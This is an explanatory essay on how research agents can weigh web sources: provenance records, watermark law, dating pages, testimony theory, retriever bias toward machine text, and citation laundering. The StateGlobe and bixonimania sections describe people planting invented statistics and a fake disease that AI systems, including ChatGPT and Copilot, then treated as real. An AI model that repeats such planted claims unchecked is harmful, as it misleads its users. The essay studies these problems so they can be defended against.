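C2PA designed its records for files such as photographs and videos, and they are harder to attach to text. Version 2.4 of the specification provides three methods, according to the documentation for the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can include the record in its HTML or link to it. Structured text, such as computer code, can hold it in a comment. Plain text can hold it as a string of invisible characters, which survives copying and pasting.

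Using invisible characters to store the record in text is controversial. A document from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital characters, describes the method as a violation of the standard. Publishers can avoid the problem by storing the record in a separate repository, which C2PA recommends for formats that can't hold an embedded record.

A research agent may never receive a page's signed provenance record, because text extractors would discard a record in the HTML along with the other markup. An extractor that removes unusual characters would also destroy a record embedded in plain text. The fetch tool would therefore have to verify the page before extraction and pass the result to the model as a separate field.

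Support is much better for other media than for text, so an agent can check some of the pictures on a page more easily than the words around them. OpenAI has a public web tool for checking whether its models generated an image or audio file. Its images carry both a C2PA record and an invisible watermark, which is useful because a screenshot or a change of format can remove the record. Anthropic has a free checker for credentials issued by Claude.

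### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. It took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until December 2. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, both limit the delay to those older systems, while another law firm, Reed Smith, describes all of Article 50(2) as postponed to December. Jarovsky also confirms that the grace period has ended. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

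The Act doesn't require providers to mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing. Article 50(4) separately requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore lawfully publish machine-written articles without a visible label.

In June 2026, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet their legal duties to mark and label AI-generated content. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes the code as voluntary, but the legal duties are binding. About 190 organisations have signed the code, but only 82 signed the section on marking, according to GeekWire. Those 82 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral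 and OpenAI. Companies that haven't signed must justify their own methods to regulators, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission has not found any single technique good enough, so it expects companies to combine several, such as watermarks and signed records.

The code doesn't require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, explained that watermarking harms the quality of very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Product reviews and social media comments are often shorter than that, and they are among the easiest places to plant a false claim.

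California's AI Transparency Act doesn't help with text because it covers only images, video and audio. It requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to include disclosures and offer a free detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* amendment moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms that the first requirements took effect then. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms will also have to detect provenance data in the content they carry, and duties for camera makers follow in 2028.

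### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose an agent has a watermark detector, but only 30% of machine-written pages still have a watermark it could find. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of all other pages. It would leave about 75% of machine-written pages and 99% of human-written pages unflagged, so the likelihood ratio for a page without a flag is about 0.76 (75/99). If an unflagged page had a 25% chance of being machine-written before the test, it still has about a 20% chance afterwards.

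If every machine-written page had a watermark and the detector caught 95% of them, the ratio would drop to about 0.05, and the same page would have less than a 2% chance of being machine-written. The value of a missing watermark as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how widely watermarks are used. Honest users also leave watermarks in place more often than people with something to hide, who can use an unmarked model or have a second model rewrite the text, so a missing watermark is especially weak evidence about planted pages.

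The same logic applies to missing signatures, except that the relevant adoption rate is the individual publisher's. Suppose an unsigned article appears under a newspaper's name. If the newspaper signs 5% of its articles, 95% of its genuine articles are unsigned too, so the missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. If it signs 99%, a forgery is about 100 times more likely to be unsigned than a genuine article is. The agent would first have to check that the signature wasn't lost when another site republished the article or when the agent's own tools extracted the text.

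### Dating a page without anyone's key

An agent can investigate a page's age using public records. The most useful are archive captures, such as the dated copies of web pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A capture shows that a text existed by a certain date, and the publisher can't backdate it by editing the page because a third party made the copy. A trusted time-stamp in a C2PA record can serve the same purpose, but far fewer pages have one.

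An archive capture from before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 is strong evidence that a person wrote the text, because machine-written pages were rare then. Language models could already write passable articles. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since 2020, and companies were selling marketing tools based on it, but far fewer people used these tools than use chatbots now.

Suppose one page in 500 from that period was machine-written. If the good detector from the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 95, flagged one of these pages, the chance that a machine wrote it would still be only 16%. Captures from before 2020 are even stronger evidence of human authorship, though websites were already publishing machine translations and weather or company reports that software generated from templates.

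The agent has to check that the capture contains the passage, because a site can put new text at an old address. It can't conclude much from a missing capture, since archives skip many pages and some sites block them. An old date also doesn't make a claim true, as the joke about glue on pizza shows. The test is no use for recent events. Every page about the mathematical results of 2026, for example, is too new to pass it.

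A domain's registration date usually gives the earliest date at which a site could have published a text, while an archive capture gives the latest date by which the text must have existed. Agents can look up the registration date through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), the successor to WHOIS. But if a registration lapses and someone registers the name again, the creation date usually starts over, even though the old site may have published for years. If someone buys the name before it lapses, the old date remains, so the new owner's site looks long established.

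Certificate transparency logs provide another check. Websites need a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and certificate authorities record nearly all new ones in public logs. A domain's first entry shows roughly when someone set up a secure site there. Certificates identify the domain, not who wrote its articles, but they can reveal connections between sites. If a dozen supposedly unrelated review sites all received their first certificates on the same afternoon, that would be a reason to look for a common owner, although hosting companies also set up certificates for unrelated customers in batches.

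Suppose an agent finds a vacuum cleaner review dated June 2021 on a domain registered in March 2026. The domain's first certificate dates from two days after registration, and its first archive capture from April. The review can't have appeared on that domain in 2021 unless the domain had an earlier owner. It may have been moved from another site, so the agent should search for a distinctive sentence from the review and look for older captures elsewhere. If the agent finds the same text in a capture from 2021, a person almost certainly wrote it. If the agent finds nothing, it should disregard the printed date and treat the review as a page from 2026.

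## Does machine authorship make a claim less credible?

Even when a language model probably wrote a page, whether anyone checked its claims matters most. Machine authorship is a reason for less trust mainly when the agent can't find that out. Other views also have merit. Some people hold that origin is irrelevant once the agent knows the source's track record and the evidence for the claim. Others discount machine-written text because nobody answers for it, or because it is so easy to produce that false pages multiply and repeat one another's mistakes.

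### When origin stops mattering

In probability theory, one fact *screens off* another if, for anyone who knows the first, learning the second changes nothing. Let K stand for everything an agent already knows about a page, including its publisher, its track record and the evidence it offers. K screens off origin if the following ratio is the same for a human author as for a machine:

P(page asserts the claim | claim is true, origin, K) / P(page asserts the claim | claim is false, origin, K)

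A formal proof that has passed three proof checkers is very strong evidence for its claim, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Most web pages offer much weaker evidence, and an agent can then use their origin as a proxy for facts it doesn't have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page checked by an editor asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, whether a human or a machine wrote it. For an unchecked page, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that editors check 70% of human-written pages and 20% of machine-written ones. An agent that knows only a page's origin should then use a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 for a human-written page (0.71/0.16) and 2.2 for a machine-written one (0.56/0.26). If the agent learns that an editor checked the page, the ratio is 8 whoever wrote it.

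Origin can still matter when a source has a good track record, because the record is evidence about the process that produced it, and that process can change. If a local news site with ten years of accurate reporting replaces its reporters with a model, those ten years are weak evidence about next week's articles. But a machine-written report may be better checked than most blogs if the agent that wrote it opened and compared its sources.

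A page's style is a poor guide to whether anyone checked it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit the products of a human practice, informing one another, without taking part in it. It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of that practice more consistently than details such as who said something and in what words. A machine-written page can therefore read like a well-sourced report even when there are no sources behind it.

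### Weighing a page of unknown origin

Usually an agent has to judge a page without knowing who wrote it. Suppose the page is either a checked human report or an unchecked machine-written page, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the human report. The probabilities in the first two rows are again assumptions, not measurements:

| | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts the claim if false | Likelihood ratio |
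|---|---|---|---|
| Checked human report | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Unchecked machine-written page | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Unknown, 60% likely to be human | 0.68 | 0.18 | 3.8 |

The last row averages the probabilities in each column before dividing:

- If the claim is true: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- If the claim is false: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18

For a claim that started with a 10% chance of being true, the page of unknown origin raises the probability to about 30%. A checked human report would have raised it to 47%, and an unchecked machine-written page to 16%.

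A simple average of the two ratios would be about 5.5, which is too high. If the claim is false, a page that asserts it is twice as likely to be machine-written as human-written (0.12 against 0.06), so the ratio for machine-written pages, the lower of the two, should get twice the weight.

A detector's result would change the 60% estimate. At Open Pangram's measured error rates on English pages, a flag would cut the chance of a human author to about 9% and the page's likelihood ratio to 1.9. Without a flag, the ratio would rise to about 5.7. Even if a machine certainly wrote the page, the ratio would be 1.7, so the page would still slightly support its claim.

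The calculation also assumes that a human author is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. That is unrealistic if somebody is using a model to spread a false claim. If the chance of a human author were 60% for a true claim and 30% for a false one, the ratio would fall from 3.8 to 2.8.

### Text that nobody answers for

The objection that nobody is accountable for machine-written text draws on the philosophy of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker.

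*Reductionists*, who include David Hume and Elizabeth Fricker, require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. A machine-written source with a good record can meet this standard, while an unknown human blogger does not. Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" because nobody is making a statement. But Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Fricker doesn't think discovering that the announcements are automated undermines a hearer's reason to believe them.

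Reductionists also say that the reasons for trusting a speaker can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Critics reply that this requirement is often impossible to meet, because if you check Alice's word against Bob's and Bob's against Carly's, you either go in a circle or never finish. A person can sometimes check a claim by going to look. A research agent mostly reads what others have written, so it has fewer ways to check a claim without relying on testimony, though it can, for example, run a calculation or have a proof checked.

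*Non-reductionists*, such as Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady, think hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Reid based this partly on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, which we can't simply assume a language model shares. Jennifer Lackey tests the view by imagining that passing aliens drop a notebook. It contains a report, apparently in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it still seems irrational.

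Machine-written text is less mysterious than the notebook, because people can measure how often models are wrong. For a non-reductionist, "a model wrote this" is a reason for doubt if such pages are often wrong on the subject in question. Reductionists ask a similar question about how reliable such pages are, but the two sides start from different defaults when there is no evidence either way.

On the *assurance view*, which Richard Moran defends, someone who tells you something also gives you their guarantee that it is true, which helps to justify your belief. If no person vouches for a machine-written page, it comes with no such guarantee. In reply, Lackey imagines that Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend gave the guarantee only to you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, she seems to have just as good a reason to believe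 that the shop is open. Research agents are often in Evelyn's position, reading pages that people wrote for somebody else, so if the missing guarantee doesn't weaken her reason for belief, it doesn't weaken theirs either.

A machine-written claim may also not express a belief. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models don't form beliefs, weigh evidence or have anything at stake. But people can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she is saying. In another of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the textbooks but doesn't believe them, and her pupils still seem to gain knowledge. She is a good source because she relies on the textbooks, and a model's output can likewise be reliable because of what it draws on.

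Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make the most direct case against relying on machine output. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that asserting a claim means taking responsibility for defending it. In their view, machines can't be held responsible, so machine output isn't testimony and gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady concede, though, that a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things can be informative. The parrot isn't asserting anything, but someone who knows how reliable it is can infer that something red is nearby. They say the person who draws that conclusion is responsible for it. A likelihood ratio measures this kind of correlation, so an agent can use one without deciding whether machines can testify. Their argument applies more strongly to the agent's report, because a citation to an unsigned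 machine-written page gives the reader nobody to question.

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) gives more practical reasons for caution. People who publish a claim risk some of their reputation, and readers can track how often they are right and ask how they know. The essay adds that people asked about a specialised subject they don't know will generally admit it, while the models of the time often gave misleading or false summaries. These differences affect the likelihood ratio, because a source that answers even when it lacks the relevant knowledge is more likely to assert something false.

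According to the essay, the thinking that produced a text still affects how credible it is, even after the reader has seen the text. This is true of a bare assertion. "The battery lasts 60 minutes" is more credible from an engineer who timed it than from a model that guessed. The thinking matters much less for a calculation that the reader can repeat.

Accountability also depends more on who vouches for a page than on who wrote it. An editor who checks and signs a machine-written draft has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous writer at a content farm has little. The EU draws a similar distinction by exempting reviewed text from its disclosure rule.

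### When pages cost almost nothing

When web pages become easier to produce, they can become weaker evidence even if each page is as accurate as before. Harris (2022), writing shortly before ChatGPT's release, described how the internet often immerses reliable sources in "a sea of counterfeits". Language models have since made the counterfeits much easier to produce.

Suppose ten sites cover a topic, and each independently has a 10% chance of asserting a claim if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. An agent that searches for the claim will find at least one supporting page 65% of the time if it is true and 18% of the time if it is false, a ratio of about 3.6. With 100 such sites, the agent will almost always find one if the claim is true, but will also find one 87% of the time if it is false, so the ratio drops to about 1.15. Finding a supporting page is then almost no evidence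 for the claim, even though individual pages are no less accurate.

An agent that could see all 100 sites would be better off than before, since it could expect about ten supporting pages for a true claim and two for a false one. But a search for the claim tends to return only the pages that mention it. Counting pages also works only if their errors are independent, and pages written by the same model may share mistakes. Shared mistakes reduce how much a second page adds, though not the value of the first page an agent reads.

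This problem is worst for subjects where publishers have a motive to produce many pages, such as product comparisons. If the agent searches for "60-minute battery" and finds a page confirming the figure, it has learned little. It would learn more by choosing a testing laboratory first and then looking up its results.

### Do search tools and models favour machine-written text?

An agent's search tools can favour machine-written text, though the agent may have reasons to discount it. Many search systems use a *neural retriever*, a model that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the question's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers tend to rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, which they called *source bias*.

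Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result. They used two collections of human-written passages, of 5,183 and 109,739, along with versions that the model Llama 2 had rewritten without changing the meaning. Four retrievers each searched both versions together, and all four tended to rank the rewritten passages higher in both collections. In the smaller collection, the retriever TAS-B put the human version of a correct passage first for 20% of queries and the machine version first for 32%.

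All four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions paired with passages people had marked as relevant. When Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers without this kind of training, the preference varied between models and collections. For example, before MS MARCO training, the retriever Contriever put the human version first for 28% of queries in the smaller collection and the machine version for 23%. Afterwards, the figures were 24% and 31%.

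In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and found the same pattern. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels leaned towards machine-written text on every dataset, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. Results for the other eight were mixed, but training three of them on MS MARCO moved them towards machine-written text.

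Researchers still dispute the cause. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to low perplexity, the predictability that some detectors look for. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the retrievers' internal representations and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn to use fluency and specificity as a shortcut, because the passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest, as does machine-written text. Perplexity alone explains little in their data too, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was no stronger than −0.033.

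These studies compared passages with the same meaning, so favouring the machine version didn't make the results less accurate. But the bias gives an advantage to anyone who has a model rewrite a page, including someone planting a false claim. It also changes the mix of pages an agent reads. If it made machine-written pages 1.5 times as likely to appear, the 60% chance of a human author in the earlier example would fall to 50%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.8 to about 3.3. Commercial search tools may use other retrievers. The bias is less consistent in systems that match keywords, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

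Language models can have a similar preference when they choose between items. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between items on the basis of a human and a machine description, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen people, six for each type of item, made the same choices for descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

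| Share choosing the item with the machine-written description | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 text | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 text | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 text | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 text | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 text | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 text | 57% | 56% |

Both descriptions in a pair covered the same item, so a model that favoured one was treating its style as evidence about the item. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), calls this a likely bias for products but leaves the question open for papers, because an abstract's style may fairly indicate how well the paper is written. The human comparison is also small.

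The models don't seem to favour their own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 choices from the experiment. After adjustment for how attractive each model's text was to all the others and how much each chooser liked machine-written text in general, a model's own text had an advantage of only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true advantage could be zero. A page polished by one model would therefore probably appeal to the others too.

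Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, reached a different conclusion about résumés. Models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people or other models, even when the study controlled for content quality. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) puts this self-preference at 68% to 88% across major models. The conclusions may differ because of the task or the choice of models. Żatuchin also cites research in which rewriting competing answers in a single style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so style probably explains part of the effect.

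An experiment by Tan and colleagues is closer to what research agents do. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculates that the models' bias towards generated passages was about 15 points stronger when they had written the passage themselves. But a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the stronger bias could come from that agreement rather than from the passage's style.

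Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, so current agents may behave differently. Laurito and colleagues also tested which item a model would choose, not which claim it would believe. Telling a model who wrote a page isn't a safe correction either, because Germani and Spitale found in 2025 that such labels systematically bias models' judgements of a text, according to the University of Zurich. A developer who labels pages "probably machine-written" would need to measure how much the model then discounts them, including the true ones.

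## How does an unfounded claim come to look well sourced?

A claim can collect citations from newspapers, journals and governments even if no one ever had evidence for it. In *citation laundering*, an unfounded claim gains standing as better-regarded sources repeat it. This often produces *circular sourcing*, in which pages appear to confirm one another but all trace back to the same source, or sometimes to each other. Both happened long before language models existed, and most of the people involved repeated something plausible in good faith without checking where it came from.

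AI assistants now repeat many such claims. In *Zombie Stats*, Grenfell (2026) asked five assistants 200 questions that call for a number, then traced 1,285 of the statistics they cited. Fewer than half led to a study with the same finding. All five assistants said that 44% of salespeople give up after one follow-up, but Grenfell could find no study behind that figure. These results are only a rough guide, because a failed search doesn't prove that no study exists, and Grenfell's employer, Trakkr, sells software for getting brands into AI answers.

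### From first guess to lost original

Suppose a blogger guesses that households replace their vacuum cleaner every 4.2 years. The guess could become an established statistic like this:

| Stage | What happens | What an agent can look for |
|---|---|---|
| First assertion | The blogger publishes the guess | The earliest dated copy, which gives no source or method |
| Repetition without checking | Twenty shopping sites copy it | The same figure in similar words, with no new detail |
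| Citation by a better-regarded source | A newspaper prints it and credits "research" | A link to one of the copies, or no link at all |
| Citation of that source | A trade report and other articles cite the newspaper | Several chains of citations that meet at one article |
| Loss of the original | The blog closes and nobody mentions it again | Dead links, or a final source that contains no data |

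Real cases can skip a stage or go through the stages in a different order. An agent tends to start near the end of the process, because a search is more likely to return the newspaper than the blog. It has to follow the citations back until it reaches data or the citations run out.

### A nickname added to Wikipedia

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a Latin American relative of the raccoon. He added, without a source, that people also call it "a Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. By the time Randall (2014) told the story in the New Yorker's *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*, the nickname had appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from a university press. Wikipedia still included it and now cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence.

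The newspaper had probably taken the name, directly or indirectly, from the encyclopedia, which then cited the newspaper. Wikipedia's editors call this *citogenesis*, a word the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined in 2011.

Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so an agent can find the edit that introduced a claim and compare its date with that of the source. Here the source appeared about two years after the claim. That is a warning sign but not proof, because editors often add newer and better sources to true statements. The agent would then check whether the Telegraph article gave any evidence of its own, or whether anyone used the name before July 2008. Randall reported that a Google search found no earlier mention.

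### How scientists cite a belief into a fact

Scientific papers list their references, so researchers can map how a claim spreads. Greenberg (2009), in the BMJ article *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, forms in patients' muscles and damages them. He found 242 papers that addressed the belief, connected by 675 citations. These citations formed 220,553 different paths from paper to paper that supported it.

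Citation paths multiply much faster than evidence does. If one paper reports an experiment, and ten later papers each cite all the papers before them, the newest paper has 512 citation paths back to that single experiment.

Greenberg described several ways authors had distorted the evidence. One was *citation bias*. Four papers from the same laboratory had data supporting the belief and received 94% of the citations to the original data, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Another was *amplification*, in which papers with no data on the question add to the network of support. Authors also turned hypotheses into facts simply by citing them as facts. Some researchers then used the belief to justify applications for public funding.

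The same thing has happened with surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies, whose authors mostly cited others who shared their belief in the operation. An article that cast doubt on its effectiveness received only two citations. An agent that works backwards through reference lists is therefore likely to miss the contrary evidence and needs to search for it separately.

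Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's method to two claims that policymakers routinely use. The claims are that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. The team collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that made either claim or were cited in support of it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support contained original data.

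About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% of those for the water figure, ended without data. Half of these paths stopped at a document that made the claim without support, and the other half at one that didn't contain the claim. For example, at least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the figure isn't in that report.

The earliest primary source the team found for the crop figure was a forecast that 40% of the world's grain supply in 2000 would need to come from irrigation. Later authors applied the figure to crops or food in general. Small changes like this were common, and in 9% of citation paths a qualified claim became a definite one, such as when "40–45%" became "40%". An agent can look for such changes by comparing the wording of each citation with that of its source.

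The UN database Aquastat, the most frequently cited source for both figures, has data on irrigated grain for only 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas. Most of those values are carried over from earlier years.

A claim without a good source can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from the available data, they got 45% to 90% for water and 18% to 50% for wheat and maize. Each range includes the familiar figure, although about 80% of the grain simulations came out below 40%. An agent should give the range and explain that the usual figure is poorly supported, rather than omit the figure or call it false.

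### One set of forgeries, several intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies often hide their sources even from allies, so an agency that receives a report may be unable to check the original. Between October 2001 and March 2002, Italy's military intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. All three came from the same set of forged documents, but they seemed to build on one another, and one gave the supposed text of the agreement.

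Copies reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and a State Department analyst soon doubted them. In January 2003 President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, received copies the next month. On March 7 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents weren't authentic. One letter, dated October 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, a mistake that anyone with the letter and a list of Niger's ministers could have found.

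It is still unclear how much the British claim relied on the forgeries. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 called the claim well founded, because Britain had other intelligence and hadn't seen the forged documents when it made its assessment. The CIA had concluded in June 2003 that, without the documents, it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. Outsiders can't resolve this without seeing the other intelligence. A research agent faces a similar problem when several articles credit "industry sources" or the same expensive market report.

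### Fifty thousand invented statistics

In March 2026 Metehan Yeşilyurt bought a new web domain for a site he called StateGlobe and had GPT-4.1 write 50,000 pages of statistics about marketing, e-commerce and web technology in a single day. He later added 15,000 list articles, which brought the total cost to about $50. By his own account, the model invented every number and he checked none of them (Yesilyurt, 2026, *Publish stats, get cited*).

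Google indexed nearly the whole site within a week, but the site's visibility collapsed after two updates to Google's search system. ChatGPT kept using the site, requesting its pages about 72,000 times while answering questions in the 30 days before he wrote his account in October. More than 330 other sites linked to it, including Shopify's and DHL's. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), the French translation of a second account, he adds that his numbers had appeared in an academic paper, an Indian business publication and investment research by Qatar's largest financial group.

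If he is right, a better-regarded source cited the numbers within seven months of their first being asserted. The next stage would be someone citing the bank's research for them, which he hasn't reported. A page request also doesn't show that ChatGPT repeated any of the numbers, nor does a link show that anyone relied on them.

His evidence has other limits, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*. Yeşilyurt works for Peec AI, which sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. The measurements come from his own accounts, and he doesn't identify the paper or the research note precisely enough for others to check. The German and French articles both rely on what he says, so they don't confirm it.

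Even his own figures vary. An earlier post, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*, describes 60,000 pages made in under 30 minutes with a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano. Its headline gives more than 30,000 visits from OpenAI's crawler in 12 hours, while the text of the version on his website gives 29,000 or more. These differences are small. He had been writing publicly about the site all along, so anyone who searched for its name before citing it would have had a good chance of finding out that its numbers were invented.

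### A disease with joke funders

In 2024 a team led by the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström posted two preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed, about bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by using computers. The team had invented the disease to see whether AI systems would treat it as real. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was doing so, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*.

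The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, their authors didn't exist, and they listed "the University of Fellowship of the Ring" as a funder. Walker (2026), in *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, reports that the acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and that the text said outright that the whole paper was made up. An agent that read either preprint to the end would have known it was fake, but one that relied on a title and a search snippet might not have.

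Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper after an inquiry from *Nature*, according to the newsletter aicentral. Osmanovic Thunström thinks researchers who make this mistake have used AI tools to compile references without checking them.

The story of the hoax soon became distorted too. A widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral explains, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. An agent asked about the hoax would therefore have to trace the figures in the debunking as carefully as those in the preprints.

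### References that nobody opened

Sometimes a well-regarded publisher makes the unfounded claim itself, so the claim looks credible from the start. On October 28, 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies around the world were using AI agents to serve their customers. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references, published an investigation of the report on June 12, 2026. KPMG withdrew the report after several of the organisations it described said the claims about them were untrue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

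GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 references pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to identify. Of the 33 identifiable sources, 14 didn't support the claim attached to them. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company for the company's use of AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. A source about a Dutch telecoms firm used "agents" to mean human employees.

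GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published its verdict on every reference, so others can repeat the check. The Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. GPTZero suspects the errors occurred because KPMG's writers copied the output of an AI research tool, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system they used or how much of the work it did.

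Reports that the false claims reached other AI systems are also hard to assess. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) states that they had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. It credits another Ukrainian outlet, which had relied on GPTZero. An agent that found both articles would still have only one source, GPTZero, and would need to look at its evidence.

Academic papers have the same problem. GPTZero found more than 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, according to Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. An audit of peer-reviewed medical papers found fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of them, including one article in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. Some fabricated references have already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform patient care, according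 to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

### What has changed, and what would have stopped each claim

Language models have mainly sped up the early stages. One person can now publish tens of thousands of unfounded claims in a day, and an AI tool can repeat them within weeks. *New sources of inaccuracy* adds that a model can produce a false claim nobody intended, so false claims no longer have to start with a person who is mistaken or lying.

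The next step has changed much less. A better-regarded source still has to repeat the claim without checking it, and some still do. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* describes human reporters picking up invented stories from AI-written sites, much as newspapers once picked up the coati's nickname.

Fairly simple checks would have stopped most of these claims:

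| Claim | How long it stood | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| "Brazilian aardvark" | Almost six years | Compare the date of the edit with the date of its source |
| Beta amyloid damages muscle | More than a decade | Search for studies with contrary data |
| Irrigation produces 40% of crops | Decades | Follow the citations until they reach data |
| Niger's uranium deal | 17 months | Look up who was foreign minister on the date of the letter |
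| StateGlobe's statistics | Up to seven months | Look for a method, then search for the site's name |
| Bixonimania | About two years | Read the preprint |
| KPMG's case studies | Seven and a half months | Open the references, or ask the companies |

The recent claims didn't last as long, but that may be because the table can only include claims that somebody has already exposed. Any claim from 2026 that will last for decades can't be in it yet. The inventors of StateGlobe and bixonimania also knew the truth from the start.

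Counting citations wouldn't have helped with any of them, and the counts are now easy to fake. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how a data scientist at the University of Michigan noticed a new citation of her work. It came from a rewritten copy of one of her own papers, credited to six authors who didn't exist.

Checking has become easier too. An agent can open 45 references in minutes, which would take a person most of a day. It has to look for the claim in each one, because a real reference can be irrelevant. For example, KPMG's report accurately cited an article about the Swiss bank UBS, but the article didn't describe the AI agents in question.

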